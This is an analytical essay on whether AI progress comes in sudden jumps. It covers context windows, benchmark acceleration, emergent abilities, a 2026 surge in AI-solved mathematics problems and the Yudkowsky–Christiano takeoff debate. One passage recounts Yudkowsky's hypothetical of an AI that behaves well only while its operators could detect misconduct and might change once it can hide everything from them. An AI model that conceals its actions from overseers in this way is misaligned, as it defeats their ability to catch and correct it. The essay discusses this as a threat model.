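Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had been growing about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. The leading developers then settled near one million tokens, whereas growth at that pace would have taken Llama 4 Scout's 10 million to nearly 3 billion by December 2026. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports a million for Anthropic's best public model, and AI Toolbox (2026) gives 1,048,576 for the Gemini 4 family.

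OpenAI's context windows even shrank for a while. GPT-4.1 had a million-token window in April 2025, but the later GPT-5.2 had only 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Lassfolk's list of models shows a return to a million with GPT-5.4.

By then, access to long context depended more on price than on technical feasibility. The Claude 3 models could already accept over a million tokens in March 2024, as the developer Simon Willison notes, but most customers got 200,000 until 2025. Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts in March 2026. OpenAI still doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so filling the window once costs about $18. Gemini app users without a paid plan get only 32,000 tokens.

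Designs that need less computation may restart the growth in context length. SubQ Savant uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the model takes 10.28 seconds to produce the first word of its answer to a million-token prompt and 45 seconds for a four-million-token prompt. The wait is 4.4 times as long for four times the text, whereas the number of comparisons would have grown 16-fold with full attention.

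### Advertised and usable length

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them all accurately. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy, averaged over two tests, falls to 80%. In one test, the model answers questions about stories. In the other, it retrieves a particular passage from a long conversation that also contains a similar one.

| Model | Release | Window | Length at 80% accuracy |
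|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

The model with the longest window in the table has the shortest usable length. Usable length grew faster than the window over these months, but the individual figures are rough. Two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by a factor of nine. The 877,000 figure is an extrapolation well beyond the longest story in the test, which had 192,000 tokens. When the conversation contained seven distracting passages instead of one, that model stayed above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

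The usable share of a context window therefore depends on the task. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises retrieval above 99%, but the usual retrieval test is to find one odd sentence hidden in a long text, which a model can often do by matching words. Chroma, a database company, criticises this test as too narrow because real work also requires reasoning over ambiguous information. SubQ Savant scores 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, which mainly tests retrieval, but 68% on LongBench v2, which requires more reasoning.

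Newer tests confirm the gap. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a model with an advertised window of four million tokens scored 45.00, below most models with windows of 128,000. *CL-bench* (2026) tests how well models apply material that is new to them. Most solved about 25–35% of the tasks when the material was under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% when it exceeded 32,000. Longer material also contains more to learn, so length alone may not explain the drop.

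*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) separates question difficulty from text length by keeping its synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens while making the questions harder. The leading models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Several models did well on the easier versions, but every model's score fell sharply as the difficulty rose.

Agents have the same trouble, and their own actions keep adding text to the context. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed over 70% of tasks when the description of their surroundings was 8,000 tokens long, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Accuracy fell quickly as the descriptions grew longer. The leading closed models and the open ones were close at 8,000 tokens, but in the longer settings the closed models were two to three times as accurate.

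### What long context did for coding agents

By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a line of code takes about ten tokens, so GPT-3's window of about 2,000 tokens held some 200 lines, while a million tokens hold about 100,000. A coding agent also needs room for its instructions, the commands it has run and the resulting error messages. With 2,000 tokens, it could hardly have changed one file while keeping another in context. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists entire code repositories among the inputs the model can take.

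Large projects still don't fit in a model's context window. The biggest software tasks in ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks for agents, involve over 100,000 lines of changes. Agents cope by using a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, notes and a loop in which to act. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold can replace the record of hours of work with a summary of a few thousand tokens, a step called compaction. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also describes context folding, which trains an agent to work on each subtask separately and keep only a summary of the result. This reduces the text the agent needs in view about tenfold.

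*EdgeBench* tested the effect of context length by running Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens, keeping the scaffold and the ability to save files and notes the same. The longer window raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, on a scale of 0 to 100. On the full set of 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 took roughly the last seven of its twelve hours to gain 4.4 points, so the longer window's advantage is useful but modest.

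A better model brought a larger gain. GPT-5.5 scored 48.4 on the full set and GPT-5.4 scored 39.3, although both worked with 256,000 tokens. Service problems during the GPT-5.4 runs may have widened the gap. Anthropic's two latest Fable models also have equal windows, of a million tokens, yet *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rise from 32.4% with the older model to 49.1% with the newer one on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. The newer model can also coordinate hundreds of subagents, so it can divide up a project instead of holding it all in one window.

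These comparisons can't fully separate the causes. A newer model may be better partly because it uses the same window more reliably. The *EdgeBench* experiment also began at 200,000 tokens, about a hundred times GPT-3's limit, so it measures only the last part of the growth. The first 100,000 tokens probably mattered far more, because no scaffold can do much with a model that has room for only 200 lines of code.

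The lack of long context was a bottleneck, but many small components relieved it, and the date long context arrived depends on how arrival is defined. Google gave testers a million-token context window in February 2024. By Epoch AI's measure, the first model to stay 80% accurate beyond 100,000 tokens came out in March 2025. Anthropic's customers could not fill a million-token window at the ordinary price per token until March 2026.

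## How abrupt were the jumps when measured?

Long context came in many steps, and most of the other famous components also look less sudden when dated and measured. For each idea, the table gives the year it was first published, the year it first succeeded at scale, and the gain on one suitable metric.

| Component | First published | First success at scale | Delay | Metric | Gain | Kind of suddenness |
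|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years | ImageNet top-5 error | 25.8% to 16.4% | Level jump of 3 to 6 years, then a steeper slope |
| Graphics processors for large neural networks | 2009 | AlexNet, 2012 | 3 years | Peak speed compared with one CPU | 16 times | Level jump of 4 to 6 years |
| Attention | 2014 | GNMT, 2016 | 2 years | BLEU, English to French | 28.5 to 39.9 | Fast climb |
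| Attention without recurrence | 2016 | Transformer, 2017 | 1 year | BLEU, English to French | 40.6 to 41.8 | Small step, then an advantage that grew with compute |
| RLHF | 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | 5 years | Contractors' preferences | Over 100 times the compute | Level jump here, losses on some other tests |
| Reasoning training | 2022 | o1, 2024 | 2 years | AIME score | 12% to 74% | Level jump in public, smoother inside the laboratory |
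| Memory-saving attention | 2022 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | 2 years | Longest context window | 200,000 to 1 million tokens | One of several large steps |

The starting dates are judgement calls. Researchers ran small neural networks on graphics cards as early as 2004, and counting from then would make that delay eight years. AlexNet appears twice because it combined two of the components, so its success can't be credited to either alone.

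Each idea was in print at least a year before it succeeded at scale, but anyone watching for the next breakthrough would also have had to follow many published ideas that led nowhere.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for jumps to learn how common they are in general. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the results for 38 trends, from building heights to book prices. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years ahead of it the record was. They called a jump robust if it clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

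Ten events caused robust jumps equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and five more caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, so there was no clear jump when measured by cost.

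On average, a trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2015) chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But people who follow AI watch many metrics at once. If 40 independent metrics each had a 1% chance of a large jump per decade, the chance of at least one such jump in a decade would be about a third.

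Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and one of these closely resembles a missing-component case. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners. Planes then got faster every year, but the transatlantic record didn't change because no plane could fly that far. In 1919 a plane with enough range crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Range was the missing component, and sixteen years of improvements in speed were the overhang. Grace points out that anyone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came when the first intercontinental missiles flew in 1957.

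The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

AI progress was not unusually abrupt in this search. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a short trend, and computer chess improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of its trend was notable.

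The most important finding for AI may be that sharp changes in the rate of progress tended to coincide with jumps. Such changes occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the first sign of a period of faster progress.

### Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

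Reasoning training is the best-measured recent case. A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and it chooses the values that best fit the models' actual scores with the formula

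predicted score = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in RLHF's reward model. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 would score 12%, a model at 140 would score 50% and one at 150 would score 88%. Many models have taken both easier and harder tests, which links all the tests on one scale. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

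Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning training and another to those with it. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which began with older models, found that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, the new line was already 4.7 points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the gap had grown to about 18 points, or nearly three years of progress at that rate. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and the steeper slope for the rest.

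The initial jump was also hard to recognise at the time. The small reasoning model o1-mini, released the same day as o1-preview, set a record of 136.6. Based on older models, the next record had a 90% chance of falling between about 127 and 138, so o1-mini's score was high but within that range. The full o1 scored 142.7 that December, above the range's upper limit, which was then 139. Even someone who already had Epoch AI's later estimates would have had to wait three months for a clear signal.

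The estimated date of the change also depends on whether the curve allows a jump. The earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1. A line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to reach the higher scores after a jump, which may explain the early date. If we extend the two newer lines backwards, they cross in February 2024, when no reasoning model was on sale.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four metrics. The curves included a single straight line, separate lines for the two kinds of model, an exponential curve, and a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, used it to predict the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. This method penalises curves that match the past closely but predict badly.

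Separate lines performed best overall on three of the metrics, and the line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But on each individual metric, several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well. There is therefore strong evidence for faster progress and weaker evidence for an initial jump.

The fourth metric used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, and showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

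### Time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* discusses METR's 2026 update, which added longer tasks. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Since 2024 they have doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

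After two years of growth at the faster pace, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend. If growth then returned to the old rate, someone who later saw only the end points would find a jump equal to two years of progress on the old trend, even though no single model had caused it.

A commenter on the post saw a different pattern in the stricter 80% time horizons, the length of task that models complete four times out of five. These horizons seemed to rise quickly as reasoning training first grew, then return to their earlier slope after o3, at a higher level. Other commenters attributed part of the recent growth in 50% horizons to measurement noise, a view they say some METR staff share. The best models' scores depend on the longest tasks, of which there are few.

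Time horizons also show a problem with measuring jumps in years. If models suddenly went from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks, the jump would equal less than two years of progress at METR's original rate. A ten-year jump would require a horizon more than 100,000 times as long as the previous model's. The faster a field already moves, the harder it is for any event to count as a large jump, even if it surprises people or leaves them unprepared. It is therefore less reassuring that the historical search found no large jumps in AI.

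### Was it really the reasoning training?

Within a few months, developers increased their use of reinforcement learning in post-training, models began to write out long reasoning, and companies used more compute for each answer. Epoch AI can show that progress sped up around then, but not which of these changes was responsible.

Rising spending, the obvious rival explanation, doesn't fit the timing well. Training compute had been growing three- to fourfold a year for a long time, and *METR Time Horizons* argues that it did not grow faster in 2024 and 2025. Steady growth in compute can't by itself explain a doubling in the pace of progress, but a shift of compute toward reinforcement learning might. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training compute, so companies could multiply it quickly without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only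 as fast as the total, so the post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

The researcher Toby Ord has argued that most of the recent gains came from longer answers, which cost money every time somebody uses the model. If Ord is right, capability rose faster than what users get for their money.

All three metrics that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reasoning training works best. Tasks without such checks may have improved at the old rate.

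The ECI showed no second break in the first eight months of 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, both close to the trend line. No model released by mid-August beat Fable 5, although the trend line had risen to 164.5 by then. The data do not include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's internal models, so a jump inside a laboratory would not have appeared.

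### How a metric can create or hide a jump

The S-shaped curve in the ECI implies that steady progress can look sudden on a single benchmark. In the example above, raising ability from 130 to 140 raises the score by 38 percentage points. An increase from 120 to 130 would raise it by only 10 percentage points.

The best-known dispute on this subject concerns emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, for instance, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and then scores rose sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted this rise.

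Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring caused most of the apparent jumps. Arithmetic tests usually require an exact match, so an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. The chances of getting each digit right multiply, so a model that gets each digit right 70% of the time gets a whole five-digit answer right only 17% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the right one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. Over 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, one of which was exact match. The researchers also made ordinary image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by giving them no partial credit.

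This explains many of the graphs convincingly, but the jumps still matter. Someone who adds up a bill needs every digit to be right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Partial credit can hide the point at which a system becomes useful. The practical value of the 2023 result is that the smoother metric gives earlier warning, because it shows progress that exact match can hide.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) later found jumps that remain even under continuous metrics. It compared models by their loss, a measure of how well they predict text, instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that training small models directly on a task moves the point of emergence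 towards less capable models. In the best cases, this made it possible to predict emergence in models trained with up to four times the compute, which is roughly a year's notice with compute growing about fourfold a year.

The graphs in these studies plot ability against a model's scale or loss, not the date, so a steep rise may happen slowly over time. A rise that requires a hundredfold increase in compute would take more than three years if compute grew fourfold each year. The public would still see a sudden jump if a developer skipped the intermediate sizes or didn't release those models.

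### The mathematics surge of 2026

In mathematics, the best-known counts of solved problems rose abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic added the Riemann hypothesis to the list by proving it with internal Claude models.

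On AI Impacts' scale, this is a jump of more than 34 years. The jump is larger when measured against a second baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them were resolved within a century of being proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one in three hundred open problems in six months and would need 56 years to resolve 32%. The half-life estimate comes from conjectures on Wikipedia, which are a biased sample, but no plausible correction would make the surge consistent with the old trend.

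Counts of successes can mislead if nobody reports the failures. When OpenAI published ten results around the start of August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried. In October OpenAI released 372 results, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. The list of 100 problems avoids most of this bias because the problems were ranked by prominence before anyone checked which ones AI had solved.

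AI also did not succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than finding a general proof. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The cause is only partly known, but one possible cause is the use of more compute at the time of answering, spread over many agents. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Brown describes this as a way to think for longer without waiting for years. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens and 88 hours.

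Most of the other results needed nothing like that. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent with a single prompt had produced almost all of the 372. A swarm of agents can't have been the missing component for results that one agent found alone. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes run used thousands of times as many. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, as quoted in thezvi, reports that the ten results from August came from an early version of Astra, OpenAI's next general model, rather than from a system built only for mathematics. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to show whether it included a new component.

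Steady improvement could also have produced much of the surge. Open problems are an unusual test because they are the ones mathematicians haven't been able to solve. Models could therefore improve for years, from unreliable multiplication to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, with little effect on the number solved. When they passed the level of human experts, many problems came within reach at about the same time. Similarly, the transatlantic speed record jumped once planes had the range to make the crossing. This explanation fits the low cost per result, but it can't be confirmed without finer-grained scores for the internal models.

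The list has 68 of its 100 problems left, so the pace can't continue for long. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, warns that good open problems are being used up like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent endless new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but few would teach mathematicians anything. If the count falls next year, that might only mean that the supply has run low.

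### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, during this surge, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes.

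These findings don't contradict the mathematics results. An index of many abilities can rise steadily while one of them crosses an important threshold, and the largest batches of mathematics came from another company. The findings are harder to reconcile with a statement by the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who told the Financial Times on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) links his claim to four Gemini 4 releases between 13 October and 18 November. The October report is better evidence than his statement because it is based on measurements, but it could not cover later events.

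Argon also shows how the timing of releases can create a jump. It scored 53 on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, released more than seven months earlier, scored 30. Argon's gain was 23 points over that model but 12 over Google's best Flash model, which had already reached 41. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, so the best available score did not change.

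### Components that left no story

The components in the first table are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. Many others brought small gains or none. Some of the small gains were measured in ablations. AlexNet's overlapping pooling cut the error by 0.3 points, and a newer activation function saved transformers about 15% of their compute. Most of the failures are even less well documented, since researchers rarely publish ideas that did nothing.

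This bias makes it easy to confuse the probability that a jump was caused by a new component with the probability that a new component will cause a jump. Suppose researchers propose 200 components in some period, and two of them cause the period's only jumps. A history of jumps will make missing components look powerful, because a component caused every jump in it. But a newly proposed component had only a 1% chance of causing one.

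Fame is a poor guide to how abrupt an advance was in other technologies too. AI Impacts expected penicillin to have caused a jump in the treatment of syphilis but found none. An earlier drug had worked about as well for patients who took it, although it was much more unpleasant. Whitney's cotton gin probably caused a moderate jump, but two obscure earlier gins may have caused larger ones.

A fairer test would choose ideas without regard to whether they succeeded. Researchers could take every new training method presented at one conference in, say, 2017, and measure how much each improved performance five years later at several scales. Testing at several scales matters because an idea that looked useless in 2017 might help more as compute increases.

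## Could a last missing component make AI suddenly far more capable?

Most new components change little, and even the famous ones mostly moved AI forward by months or a few years. But the last component a system needs before it matches people at nearly everything might still bring a much larger jump.

People who expect one last component to make AI suddenly far more capable have two different kinds in mind. Issa Rice's wiki distinguishes a "secret sauce", a large conceptual breakthrough that nobody has made yet, from a "missing gear", a small final part that makes everything else work. Finding a secret sauce would probably take deep research, while a missing gear could be a lucky tweak by a team only slightly ahead of its rivals.

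Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden jump, has described it in two different ways. In some passages quoted on the wiki, intelligence comes mostly from deep insights about architecture. In others, a lead of seven days is enough to leave every competitor behind, which hardly leaves time for a deep discovery. Yudkowsky also remarks that gears making up 2% of a machine's mass can account for far more than 2% of its performance. Engineers can build a machine around a missing part, but evolution never did, so it can't have been missing a gear in the literal sense.

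The wiki also quotes Wei Dai, who argues that John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as a typical professor's, so a few design tweaks might bring a similar improvement in AI. This is suggestive at best, because two brains with the same architecture can still differ in thousands of small ways that add up.

### Humans and other apes

The main evidence for both versions is the gap between people and chimpanzees. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that the two brains have the same parts. The human brain is three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently. It has no special module for engineering, yet humans have been to the moon.

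Yudkowsky and Soares compare a sudden gain in AI capability to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations less than one neutron is left on average. If every 1,000 produce 1,001, there are about 22 million after the same number of generations. A little more uranium is enough to move from the first case to the second, with no change in the underlying physics.

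AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not the ability to land on the moon, and that it is unclear whether humans are far ahead of earlier hominids by that standard. Engineers who aim directly at human-like abilities should therefore be able to build a system with a chimp-sized brain that is human-like but somewhat less capable. Much of human success may also come from language and shared knowledge rather than better individual brains.

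Yudkowsky answers that human evolution still shows how a small change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities. Natural selection changed a fairly small number of genes in an animal adapted to an ape's life. The resulting animal could chip hand axes and, with no further redesign, build nuclear power plants.

That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how quickly engineers would cross that threshold, or how useful their systems would be before they did. If size alone could cause a sudden jump, we might expect to have seen some sign of it by now. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion, according to an unofficial estimate cited in the supplement. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, equivalent to five or six successive enlargements as big as the one from chimpanzee brain to human brain. The models improved a great deal, but no single step looked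 like the change from chimpanzee to human. The threshold could still lie at a size or design that nobody has tried.

### One simple algorithm

If intelligence depends on a simple algorithm that researchers haven't found yet, finding it could cause a jump in AI capability. A simple invention takes few steps to discover, so if it is also very valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. AI Impacts lists some reasons people give for believing that intelligence is simple: evolution found human intelligence quickly, and the mental moves needed for Go might be enough for a large class of other problems. If deep learning is already that algorithm, further progress will come mostly from hardware and adjustment, which normally improve gradually.

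AI Impacts objects that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. It would change its mind if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often and there were also strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other inventions.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to give such a reason in *Foom & Doom* (2025). Byrnes thinks the human brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet reproduced, and that large language models work differently. Language models became useful early, he argues, because they imitate text by people who had already worked things out. A system that has to work things out for itself doesn't have this help, so it would look unimpressive until it could do so, and by then it would need little more to surpass us. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence,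 meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything, would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research.

This is the most specific account of the secret sauce, and it explains why earlier versions might give no warning, but it depends on a theory of the brain that is far from established. A brain-like learner could also still improve slowly, because its designers would have to find and fix a long series of dull engineering problems, as happened with neural networks.

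### Weak skills and thresholds

A system that replaces a person has to be good enough at every part of the job. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, its other skills may be far above human level. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles long before they are safe enough to drive alone. Bicycle safety would then jump when self-driving cars became common.

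AI Impacts replies that large jumps should then happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, but such replacements are common and large jumps are rare. It adds that people can combine their own skills with the machine's before it is complete, as drivers already do with satellite navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that some strengths can't be combined in this way. For example, a computer's speed is of little use to a car that still needs a human to steer.

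Because today's models read and write much faster than people, automating the last part of a job can greatly speed up the whole job. Suppose AI does 95% of a research job 1,000 times faster than a person, and a person still does the other 5%. By Amdahl's law, the whole job gets done only about 20 times faster. If AI then does the last 5% at the same speed, the whole job gets done 1,000 times faster, which is about a 50-fold gain from the final step.

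Whether anyone would see a 50-fold jump depends on how gradually the human share of the work disappears. When that share is 1%, the job already goes 91 times faster, and at 0.1% it goes 500 times faster. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent RLHF, expects the share to shrink gradually, so that people are only modestly improving the output by the time they leave. Yudkowsky thinks this poorly describes how people stopped mattering in Go. For the 50-fold jump to happen, the missing component would have to be a skill that machines lack almost entirely until they suddenly gain it.

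Steady progress can make a technology suddenly useful without any missing component, as when gradually improving boats can finally reach the next island. AI Impacts argues that heavy spending would raise cost along with performance, and that someone would still have to explain why AI is more prone to such jumps than other technologies. The point where AI goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better is one candidate for such a threshold, but it is spread over a wide range because people differ widely in skill and a machine passes them at different times on different tasks.

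Yudkowsky gives an example that is harder to answer. An AI system that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. If it could hide everything, it would lose that reason, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour. The economic reply doesn't work here, because no customer is bidding for better concealment and no price rises as systems get closer to hiding everything.

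### Does a worse version come first?

The dispute is about "takeoff", the transition from AI that is merely useful to AI far beyond human ability. According to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side against Yudkowsky in 2008, and Christiano later took it over.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI first, because a slightly worse version of anything is easier to build, and that this worse version would already transform the world. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. "Slow" takeoff means that AI has large effects *earlier*, before superintelligence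 arrives.

Part of the argument is financial. If a company can raise some sum to build an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to build one that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Yudkowsky responded to the essay line by line and disputed its step from technology to impact. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier, he noted, and the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none "that flew but 80% slower".

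This is what we'd expect under the multiplicative model. Some of Yudkowsky's other examples are weaker. He lists the transformer, but its first version beat the best earlier model at French translation by only 1.2 points. In a later supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer looks like a modest boost, but they reply that AI still became qualitatively more useful.

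In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that doesn't work until someone suggests batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. Christiano agreed that this happens "all the time for individual AI projects", but said it doesn't happen at the state of the art, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements.

Christiano explained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, similarly. Individual programmers had worked on computer Go until a large laboratory took it up, and even then the jump was only a few years of progress. His explanation implies that jumps should be common in neglected fields and rare where everyone is already spending heavily. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

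This argument is convincing for components that people can name. If every laboratory knows that memory is the weak part, they will all work on it, and a poor version will appear before a good one. The argument is much less convincing for an idea that nobody has had, because nobody can direct money at it. Christiano answers that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones and overtake them later, so adopting one doesn't have to bring a giant leap.

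Yudkowsky also doubted there would be any economic warning. If designing a vaccine takes a day and getting permission to sell it takes years, an AI that designs it in an hour changes little. Growth could stay at its usual rate up to the end. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would block new factories, solar panels and data centres.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how long AI would spend near human level. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives Go as a counterexample, since AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Mathematics has since taken only a little longer. AI reached gold-medal standard in a contest for school students in mid-2025, and sixteen months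 later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On general ability, the record looks more like what Christiano expected, with many releases that each improved a little and no leap equal to many years of progress.

### Gradual but fast

Even if progress is continuous, as Christiano expects, it could still be fast. In the 2021 debate, Christiano described AI that makes AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after perhaps six months, then again after three. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last, any number of doublings would fit within 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + …). Limits such as chip production would break the pattern at some point, but AI could advance a great deal first.

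In *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), Alexander compares continuous but rapid AI progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. In the Tom Davidson model he discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and it becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

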